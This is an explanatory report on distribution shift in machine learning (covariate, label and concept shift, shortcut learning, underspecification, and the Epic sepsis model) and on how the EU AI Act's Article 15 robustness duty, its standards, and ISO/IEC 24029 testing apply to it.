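# Research on distribution shift as a way to meet AI robustness requirements

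## What is a distribution shift, and why does it make AI systems fail?

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a machine-learning model and the data it processes in use. For example, a hospital may buy a new X-ray machine, a lender may take on customers in a second country, or the lens of a traffic camera may wear. The model's error rate can then rise even though the model itself hasn't changed. Distribution shift used to concern mainly engineers, but it now concerns lawyers too, because the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems in certain high-risk uses to be robust. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point to machine-learning research on distribution shift as a source of technical solutions for meeting this requirement.

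Most of the models discussed here are functions fitted to examples. Each example pairs an input x (say, a chest X-ray) with a label y (pneumonia or no pneumonia). Developers split the examples at random into two sets. They use the larger one, the training set, to fit the model's parameters. They hold back the other, the test set, until the end to measure how well the finished model does on examples it has not seen. Deployment data are the inputs the model receives in real use, usually without labels.

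The procedure assumes that the training, test and deployment data all come from one probability distribution P(x, y), which gives the frequency of every combination of input and label. Random splitting ensures this for the training and test sets, but nothing ensures it for deployment data. (The literature calls such a test set i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed".) A test score of 95% therefore estimates average performance only on future data from P.

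### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how common each input is, and p(y) is how common each label is. p(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input, and p(x | y) is the distribution of inputs that have a given label. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out the usual names for shifts, which are based on which factor changes between an old distribution p and a new one q while the other stays the same.

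In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same, so p(x) p(y | x) becomes q(x) p(y | x). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The labels keep their meaning, but the model has never seen a drawing. The chapter also describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease that affects older men. It had samples from patients but few from healthy men, so it collected blood from university students instead. The two groups were easy to tell apart because they differed in age, hormones, diet and drinking. Patients would not differ from healthy older men in these ways, so the company had wasted its money.

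In label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same, so the joint distribution goes from p(y) p(x | y) to q(y) p(x | y). For example, influenza causes much the same cough in January as in July, but far more people have it in January. Assuming label shift makes sense when y causes x, as diseases cause symptoms.

Concept shift changes the relationship between inputs and labels, so that p(x) p(y | x) becomes p(x) q(y | x) and the same input now has a different correct label. For example, psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, and the word for a soft drink varies across the United States. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest type for any learning system, because nothing in the training data could reveal the change. Adapting to it requires further learning, possibly with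 new labelled examples.

As an extreme case, suppose that from tomorrow everything people called a cat is a dog, and the reverse. A classifier would receive the same kinds of pictures as before, but all its answers would be wrong. No method could detect the change from the inputs alone. Dive into Deep Learning concludes that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the new distribution relates to the old. Any claim that a model is robust to shift therefore rests on an assumption about which shifts can happen, even if that assumption is unstated.

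Real changes usually combine several types of shift. When a model is moved to another hospital, the scanner may be different (covariate shift), the patients sicker (label shift) and the doctors readier to diagnose pneumonia (concept shift), all at once. Another common change is sub-population shift, in which the proportions of groups in the data change but the distribution within each group stays the same.

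### The prevalence effect

Label shift can make a product unreliable even when its accuracy has not changed. Suppose a diagnostic test has 90% sensitivity (it comes back positive for 90% of ill people) and 90% specificity (it comes back negative for 90% of healthy people). A clinic uses it on 1,000 patients, of whom 20%, or 200, are ill. The test correctly flags 180 of the ill patients and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 healthy ones. The positive predictive value, the chance that a person with a positive result is ill, is therefore 180 out of 260, or about 69%.

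Now a screening programme uses the same test on 1,000 people of whom 2%, or 20, are ill. It flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 healthy people. The positive predictive value is 18 out of 116, or about 16%. In general, with sensitivity s, specificity c and prevalence r:

positive predictive value = s·r / (s·r + (1 − c)(1 − r))

Overall accuracy is 90% in both places. The test is as likely as before to give the right result for an ill person or a healthy one, so p(x | y) is unchanged. But p(y | x), which tells a doctor how likely a patient with a positive result is to be ill, has fallen sharply. An evaluation that reports only accuracy, or only sensitivity and specificity, will not show this, so evaluators also need to find out how common the condition is where the system will be used.

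### Accidents, test corruptions and attacks

None of the changes in the examples so far were meant to fool the system. Machine-learning researchers call resistance to such changes non-adversarial (or natural) robustness. It covers noise in the data and distribution shift, including shifts caused by the system's own outputs. Adversarial robustness is resistance to attackers who change the system's output by altering its input, often too slightly for a person to see. Nolte and colleagues match non-adversarial robustness to the legal duty of robustness, and adversarial robustness to the duty of cybersecurity.

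Robustness to attacks and robustness to accidents need separate measures, even though an attack looks like the worst case of an accident. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) explains why. The usual adversarial measure, for a model f and an input x, is the distance from x to the closest input x′ at which f(x′) differs from f(x). For accidents, the useful measure is the probability that the measurement errors and noise that occur in the application will change the prediction. The two can disagree when an input lies very close to a decision boundary, but in a direction that sensor noise almost never takes. An attacker would find that direction at once, while in ordinary use the prediction is quite safe. Scher and Trügler estimate the probability by random sampling, which they say suits only inputs with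 a small number of variables, so the method does not work for images.

Image researchers also distinguish between natural and synthetic shifts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the new test set consists of unmodified pictures, such as a new set of photographs of the same kinds of object, and synthetic if somebody edited existing pictures to test robustness. Synthetic shifts include adversarial examples as well as non-adversarial changes such as blur, artificial fog, simulated snow and heavy JPEG compression.

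The distinction matters because anyone can create a synthetic test in an afternoon, for example by adding blur to a test set. But Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. The models date from 2020 and were all classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that is the field's standard benchmark. Still, the result is a good reason to be wary of robustness claims based on artificial noise. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader point that "robust" means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance must hold steady and against which changes.

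### Shortcut learning

Models perform worse when the scanner changes, though the change should not have to matter much. Pneumonia is the same disease on any machine, and a radiologist who changes jobs does not have to relearn it.

AI systems often fail under distribution shift because they learned something other than what was intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scores very well on new pictures that follow this pattern, but it drops to guessing once the shapes can appear anywhere, because it had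 learned their positions.

At least three rules solve the original task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The rules agree on both the training data and the test data, because a random split puts the same coincidence in both. No i.i.d. test can distinguish them, however large it is. Similarly, cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a model can identify most of them by detecting grass, but it then fails when a cow is on a beach.

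Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this problem with real hospital data in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on both together, and kept the Indiana data for external testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

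The network trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those same two sources. In Indiana it reached 0.815.

The explanation is that pneumonia prevalence differed widely between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital would have scored 0.861 on the pooled test. A network trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray recognised NIH and Mount Sinai images more than 99.9% of the time. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, but most regions of the image also indicated the source.

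A network can identify the hospital, but that doesn't prove that the pneumonia model did so. To test this, the team built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 at those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, so that the hospital strongly predicted the disease, the score rose to 0.899 at those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

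The jointly trained model scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone, so its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its performance inside either home hospital. It lost only an advantage that came from comparing patients across hospitals and had never reflected medical skill, though people usually describe the result as a loss of accuracy at a new hospital. The evidence is also limited. Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, which leaves wide margins of error, and the models trained on a single source showed no significant loss there. The labels differed too. The software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive even when a radiologist only raised pneumonia as a possibility, so some of that 34.2% reflects a difference in definition.

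### Underspecification

Shortcuts don't fully explain these failures, because two models trained with the same recipe on the same data frequently fail in different ways. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which model it returns depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to start training.

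Their simplest illustration is a simulated epidemic. In its early weeks, the number of infections grows at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Early data determine only the value of that expression, so a fast-spreading infection with a short infectious period can fit them exactly as well as a slower-spreading one with a longer period. The resulting forecasts of the peak differ by orders of magnitude, and the starting value of the fitting procedure determines which forecast the user gets.

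Neural networks have millions of parameters and much more room for this. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, identical except for the random seed. On the ordinary ImageNet test, all of them scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's ordinary score was not a useful predictor of its score on the pixelated pictures. But for changes in brightness, the standard deviation was only about three times the ordinary one, and for a collection of real photographs in unusual settings it was about double.

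A medical example is closer to the cases a regulator would care about. The team made ten copies of a model, designed for real-world deployment, that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies again differed only in the random start of the last training stage. Their AUCs varied more on a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies had nearly the same calibration (the match between stated risk and observed frequency) on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. The sample from the new camera was small, 287 images against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical check made sampling noise an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007).

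Underspecification and the pneumonia problem call for different repairs. When data are pooled from hospitals with very different pneumonia prevalence, the model with the best possible test score uses the hospital as a predictor, so the developer needs different data or a different training objective. In an underspecified pipeline, a sound model with an equally good test score may well exist, but the pipeline has no way to select it. The developer can address this with extra tests of the properties that matter, or with constraints that rule out bad candidates. For certifiers, this means that a stress test is evidence about the particular trained model that was tested, and the result may no longer hold after retraining, even with the same data and code.

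### A sepsis model in use

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health-record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals began using it. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published an external validation (a test on data from an organisation other than the developer) covering 38,455 hospital stays. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that a patient who triggered an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the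 rest of the stay.

A good part of the gap in this case came from a change in what y meant, which is closer to concept shift than to covariate shift, though the case is often cited as a simple example of a model used on unfamiliar patients. According to Singh, Epic had identified its sepsis cases from billing codes, which staff use differently from one hospital to the next, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had in effect learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and discarded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh said the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently, and he did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

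The model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations in which the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

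Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, starting right after each had put it into service. It beat the old version at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, but its behavior still varied between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alarm threshold on the model's 100-point scale had to be 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss many more cases. Each site had tuned the model locally beforehand, so the study compares four adjusted versions and doesn't show how the untuned model would have performed across sites.

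These results show the prevalence effect. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the model had the best AUC of the four and a specificity of 96%, compared with 88% at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet only 20% of alerts were right in Cleveland, compared with 26% in Oregon, because 1.8% of the encounters analysed in Cleveland involved sepsis, compared with 6.4% in Oregon. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to validate the model on their own patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still running the original.

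## What does the law require when it asks for robustness?

A company that sells software like the sepsis model to European hospitals will probably soon have a legal duty to make it robust. The duty comes from Article 15 of the AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024 and amended in 2026. The article is less than a page long and does not define robustness, set a minimum score or mention distribution shift. The company therefore has to interpret what the article requires when a customer buys a new scanner, and there is no case law to settle the question because the duty does not yet apply.

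### Who must comply, and from when

Article 15 covers only high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first is that the system is a product that EU safety laws already regulate, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product. The second is that the system's intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include credit scoring, exam scoring and software that sorts job applications.

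Most of the duties fall on the provider, the party that develops the system or places it on the market. Under Article 16, the provider must make sure that the system meets Article 15 and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The deployer, the party that uses the system, has a lighter duty under Article 26. It must take technical and organisational measures so that its staff follow the instructions for use. In the X-ray example, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

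The EU postponed these duties in 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A credit-scoring model will have to comply eight months before X-ray software does. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards describing how providers can comply were not ready.

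### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces the article's five paragraphs, the first of which sets the general rule. Providers must design and develop high-risk systems so that they reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission conceded that any firm has to make sure its product works anyway. Nolte and colleagues quote its reason for regulating all the same, that the rule would make substandard operators improve.

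Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Tamponi and colleagues read this as an admission that adequate methods do not exist yet. Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the accuracy metrics used in the instructions for use. Paragraph 3 does not require the same for robustness, but Article 13 partly does.

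Paragraph 4 sets out the core robustness duty. Systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may arise inside the system or in its environment, particularly when it interacts with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this.

The article very probably covers distribution shift, even though it never mentions it. Paragraph 1 requires consistent performance, and a model whose accuracy falls when the scanner changes is not performing consistently, whatever the cause is called. The wording on errors, faults and inconsistencies is a less certain basis. A new X-ray machine is not an error, and it is not a fault if it works as its manufacturer intended. At most, there is an inconsistency between the environment the developer planned for and the one the model now works in. Recital 75 supports a broad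 reading because it lists "unexpected situations" alongside errors, faults and inconsistencies, but recitals explain a law's purpose and do not strictly bind anyone.

Paragraph 4 allows but does not require providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. Redundancy works well against hardware failure because two machines seldom break at the same time. It does little against distribution shift if the backup is a copy of the same model, because the copy will receive the same unfamiliar input and give the same wrong answer. A useful backup has to work differently from the model. The ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019 suggested falling back on a rule-based method or a human.

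Another possibility, mentioned in Recital 75, is for a system to safely interrupt its own operation when it is outside certain predetermined boundaries. The robustness guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), builds on this by recommending that a system alert the people in charge when its robustness is compromised and shut down if nobody responds within a safe time. These measures only help if the system can recognise that it has left its boundaries.

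In another of the guide's examples, which needs no shutdown, a company uses AI to rank employees for promotion. The system draws on several databases, so some employees' records are incomplete, which may lower their scores. The provider makes the system flag employees whose records contain less information than average, so that staff can fill the gaps. The system also produces an alternative ranking, using missing values estimated from colleagues with complete records. The alert works only if the employer has somebody to act on it, which shows why paragraph 4 requires organisational measures as well as technical ones.

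The last part of paragraph 4 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose a lender's model keeps learning from customers' repayments. It gets repayment data only from people whose loans it approved. If it wrongly rejects most applicants from one district, it collects little of the data that would reveal the mistake.

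The rule does not cover models that stay fixed after release, though these can also change their own environment. A film recommender, for example, gradually changes what its viewers like, and a fixed model will not adjust to the new tastes. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers of fixed models may still have to deal with such feedback loops under paragraph 1, because the loops can reduce accuracy.

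Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity and requires systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The attacks it lists include poisoning the training data and using adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model make mistakes.

### Accidents and attacks

Nolte and colleagues distinguish paragraph 4 from paragraph 5 by whether somebody caused the problem on purpose. If a system misreads a road sign because of snow on its camera, the failure is a matter of robustness, but if somebody put tape on the sign to fool the system, it is a matter of cybersecurity. They rely on this distinction to match the two legal duties to the two fields of robustness research.

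There is some legal evidence against such a clear division. Recital 27 of the AI Act describes technical robustness as including resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance, which machine-learning researchers call adversarial robustness.

The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines a cyber threat as any circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt network and information systems or harm their users. This definition covers accidents as well as attacks, which conflicts with the AI Act's treatment of accidental failures as robustness problems. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a provider can rely on a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act to show that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. That certificate may therefore also deal with accidental failures.

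The Act's history explains the wording of Recital 27 fairly well. The 2019 ethics guidelines placed resilience to attacks under "technical robustness and safety" and did not mention cybersecurity. A 2020 Commission white paper still listed attacks under robustness and accuracy. The Commission first separated robustness from cybersecurity in its 2021 draft law, where it moved attacks to cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues think the wording of Recital 27 is left over from before that change.

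Practical guidance often still uses the older, broader meaning of robustness. AESIA's guide has separate volumes for robustness and cybersecurity, but its robustness volume recommends combining several models partly because this helps against adversarial attacks. Tamponi and colleagues also treat resistance to attacks as one of two kinds of robustness.

The split is still the better reading of Article 15 itself. Paragraph 5 names adversarial examples and, unlike a recital, an article binds providers. The European standards bodies have also drafted a separate standard for cybersecurity, prEN 18282, and submitted it for public comment in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* listing. However, Nolte and colleagues offer their match only as a heuristic and accept that both legal terms can cover other things. The main consequence for providers is that good results in tests against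 attacks do not show compliance with paragraph 4.

### How much robustness is enough?

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Under the first standard, a provider can stop once the system is robust enough for its purpose, but the second has no obvious stopping point, because a provider can nearly always collect data from one more hospital.

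Nolte and colleagues resolve the conflict by treating paragraph 1 as the general principle and paragraph 4 as its more specific form, so for robustness, "appropriate" would mean "as resilient as possible". They add that other articles soften this requirement. Article 8 ties the requirements to the system's intended purpose and to the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9, on risk management, requires an appropriate balance between the provider's measures and allows some risk to remain.

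Suppose a provider can choose between two versions of an X-ray model. Version A is right in 95% of cases at familiar hospitals and 80% at unfamiliar ones, while version B is right in 92% and 86%. Paragraph 4, read alone, favours version B, but paragraph 1 also requires appropriate accuracy, and version A is more accurate at familiar hospitals. (Researchers disagree about whether improving robustness has to reduce accuracy in this way.) Given Article 9, a provider could probably defend either choice if it documented its reasons. Version A would be harder to defend if a third version achieved 95% and 86% at a reasonable cost. On this reading, "as resilient as possible" mainly requires providers to make easy improvements.

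The wording also makes robustness the stricter duty, since paragraph 5 only requires systems to be "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that accidental causes are mostly within the provider's control, while attackers are not. That is plausible for software bugs and faulty sensors but less convincing for distribution shift, because the provider does not decide when a hospital replaces its scanner or when a lender's customers lose their jobs.

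### What does "consistently" mean?

The Act does not define "consistently" or "lifecycle". Elsewhere it uses "lifetime", which may mean the same as "lifecycle" or may refer only to the time a system is in operation. "Lifecycle" could also include design and development. Article 2(8) exempts systems from the requirements while their developers are still building and testing them, except for testing in real-world conditions. Even so, "lifecycle" may mean that providers should think about robustness from the design stage on, and AESIA takes this view in its guide.

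Consistency is a harder problem. Nolte and colleagues suggest measuring it by the variance of a metric over time, meaning how far its values spread around their average. Low variance would count as consistent performance. They add that some variation is unavoidable and that the acceptable amount depends on the context.

Variance is an incomplete measure of consistency because it ignores the order of the results. Suppose one model's accuracy over four quarters is 92%, 90%, 88% and 86%, and another's is 88%, 92%, 86% and 90%. Both have an average of 89% and the same variance. But the first model is getting steadily worse, which suggests that its environment is changing, while the second is only fluctuating. A model that is wrong half the time every quarter would have zero variance, so consistency has to be read together with the "appropriate level" that paragraph 1 also requires.

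AESIA takes a more practical approach. The provider sets minimum levels for its robustness metrics, documents them, and has to correct the system if it falls below them. If the provider cannot correct it, the provider must change the documentation and notify the deployers. This makes it clear when a provider has to act, but the provider still chooses the minimum levels.

Both approaches look at changes over time, so neither deals with a model that performs steadily at each hospital but much better at some than at others, as the sepsis model did. Two other articles address that problem more directly.

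### Data and instructions for use

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data that providers use for training, validation and testing to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The data must also take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends the system to work. The start-up that compared older male patients with university students would have had difficulty meeting this requirement. Although the article does not use the word robustness, it addresses one of the main causes of failure under shift, which is that the training data already differ from the place of use at release.

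Article 42(1) gives providers an incentive to train and test a system on data that reflect its intended setting, because the law then presumes that the system complies with the part of Article 10 about settings. This presumption does not extend to Article 15, and the system may still perform badly once the setting has changed.

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider has tested the system and which the deployer can expect. They must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. The instructions for a sepsis model could warn that a larger share of alerts will be false in hospitals where sepsis is rare, and those for an eye-disease model could list the cameras on which the provider has tested it.

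Together these duties turn part of the robustness problem into one of disclosure. The provider defines the intended purpose, so it can state that its model is only for adults and two types of scanner. It then has fewer shifts to prepare for, and a hospital that connects a third type of scanner is departing from the instructions. But the provider's risk management must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse. If hospitals are known to replace their scanners every few years, a provider would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a new scanner.

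### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful ones, those with "systemic risk", to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues found that these rules don't explicitly require providers to make any general-purpose model robust to noisy data or distribution shift. They suggest the omission may be a result of the political negotiations, since the first draft of the Act did not cover such models. A high-risk system built on a language model, such as a tool that sorts job applications, still has to meet Article 15. The system's provider must therefore deal with any weakness in the model, even if another company made the model.

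### Guidelines and standards

The Act leaves the technical details to guidelines written by the Commission and standards written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow one has to show compliance another way.

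Article 96 obliges the Commission to write guidelines on how to apply Article 15. The guidelines it has published so far only help companies find out whether their systems are high-risk. They came out as a draft on 19 May 2026 and were open for consultation until 23 June, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. No final version seems to have followed by early December. The part on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), says that further guidelines will cover the requirements themselves. It also says that such guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

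The standards are also late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and the rest are still in development.

Work on the robustness standard has had to start again. Robustness was first covered in a joint draft, prEN 18229-2, titled "Accuracy and robustness". In December 2025 AESIA described this draft as the future foundation for assessing both properties. The comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry in the Serbian standards catalogue. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, shows that by July the number 18229-2 belonged to a draft on transparency. On 4 August the standards bodies registered two new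 projects, Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness. In August the German standards body DIN had no draft attached to the Part 5 entry in its *AI trustworthiness framework* listing, and there is no sign of a later stage since. DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, with a summary that describes transparency, so a provider who orders "Accuracy and robustness" may well receive the wrong document.

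Part 5 was registered only sixteen months before Article 15 starts to apply to credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III. The quality management standard took more than three years from the Commission's request. If Part 5 takes anywhere near as long, many providers will have to comply with Article 15 before the standard exists. The process is also hard for outsiders to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to address this.

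Even a finished standard may not specify what a provider should test. Tamponi and colleagues compare two published medical image classifiers, both convolutional neural networks. One detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it against six kinds of adversarial attack. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. The systems look similar on paper, but their developers tested for different things. To cover such differences, a single standard for all sectors would have to be either very long or very general.

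The EU has asked for standards that are both general and concrete. The Commission's Joint Research Centre wants a small number of general standards, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. In its formal request, the Commission asks for concrete, verifiable specifications and at least a range of technical options from which providers can choose. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards alone can satisfy the request. They propose adding standards for each sector and a repository of good practice that the standards bodies would keep up to date. They wrote before work on the robustness draft restarted, so their criticism concerns plans that have since changed. The existing documents are narrow. The international ISO/IEC 24029 series covers only neural networks, and its third part, on attacks and distribution shift, is still a draft.

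### The American framework

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 15. Its best-known reference is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. NIST borrows an international definition of robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances". NIST explicitly includes uses that nobody anticipated at the start, and adds that a system in an unexpected setting should behave in ways that minimise harm to people. The framework covers security against attacks under a separate heading, much as Article 15 does.

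NIST's definition covers distribution shift more clearly than the AI Act does. It is also more realistic than the definition that Tamponi and colleagues report from the first part of ISO/IEC 24029, which requires stable performance under any circumstances. No model could meet that requirement, as the example of the swapped cats and dogs shows. But NIST's phrase "a variety of circumstances" still leaves open which circumstances count and how large a fall in performance is acceptable.

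## How is robustness to shift measured, and where is the pass mark?

A company testing its product has to settle the questions that NIST's definition leaves open. Tamponi and colleagues split the problem into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The "of what" is a measure of performance, and the choice of measure can change the verdict. For a filter that picks videos for children, they would look at precision, the share of selected videos that are harmless, because losing a few good videos is better than showing one bad one. A shop that uses AI to spot shoplifters may accept false alarms and care more about recall, the share of shoplifters the system catches. If new cameras make that system raise fewer alarms, its precision can rise while its recall falls sharply, so whether it is robust to the new cameras depends on which measure the shop wanted to protect.

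The changes a system has to withstand also vary with its use. Software that reads CT scans may have to handle other scanner models, patient sizes and radiation doses, while a text classifier has to handle typos and unusual wording. Attacks matter for a self-driving car but hardly for an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. Tamponi and colleagues also expect a tester to accept only smaller deviations where errors do more harm, as in clinical decisions, but they give no figures.

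### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The closest thing to an agreed procedure is the three-part 24029 series on neural networks from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. Part 1, a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2021), surveys existing methods, which fall into three families. Statistical methods measure how far performance drops, formal methods prove properties mathematically, and empirical methods rely on experiments and expert judgement.

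Part 2, by ISO/IEC (2023), covers formal methods. In one of its examples, a network correctly labels a photograph as a car, and a formal method can try to prove that the label stays the same under any rotation of up to 5 degrees. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no answer. A proof covers only that photograph, and nobody can express "a different hospital" as a formula the way they can a rotation. For distribution shift, providers mostly need the statistical methods of Part 3.

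ISO/IEC (2025) circulated Part 3 as a draft in December 2025. Voting closed on 28 April 2026, according to its entry in the Serbian standards catalogue, and ISO/IEC still list it as under development. Publication would not by itself make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act. But work on the European robustness standard restarted only in August, so the draft is the best available guide to what a formal test might look like.

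### The test, step by step

To follow the draft, the provider of the X-ray model would first describe the domain of use, meaning the range of inputs and conditions the system should handle. (Researchers usually use "domain" for a single source of data, such as one hospital, but a domain of use can include hundreds of hospitals.) Part 2 illustrates the level of detail with a system that captures faces, where a face must measure at least 40 by 40 pixels and detection typically needs more than 70% of it to be visible. The X-ray provider might specify adults, images taken from the front, and a list of scanners.

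Next, the provider names the perturbations, the draft's word for changes that could disturb the system. The provider describes each one's type, how much it varies and how intense it gets, and justifies the choice. It can work from the top down, as when a carmaker breaks driving conditions into weather, lighting and road surface, or from the bottom up, starting from failures in the field. ISO/IEC recommend the top-down route at the start of a project. Both routes would probably have missed the metal markers in the pneumonia X-rays until somebody went looking for them.

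The provider then collects two sets of data, one for normal conditions and one for changed conditions. The sets must differ mainly in the change being tested. This is easy if the change is noise, because the provider can add noise to images it already has. Isolating the effect of a new scanner is much harder, because a scanner at another hospital comes with different patients and doctors. When Zech and colleagues compared hospitals, even the labelling method differed. The cleanest comparison would scan the same patients on both machines, but that would expose them to extra radiation.

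With the data in place, the provider runs the same evaluation on both sets and subtracts:

performance drop = performance under normal conditions − performance under changed conditions

The evaluation measures the drop in performance for each perturbation separately where possible, and then for meaningful combinations, such as an old scanner and an unusually large patient. It compares each drop with a threshold fixed before the test. If the drop is smaller than the threshold, the model counts as robust to that change.

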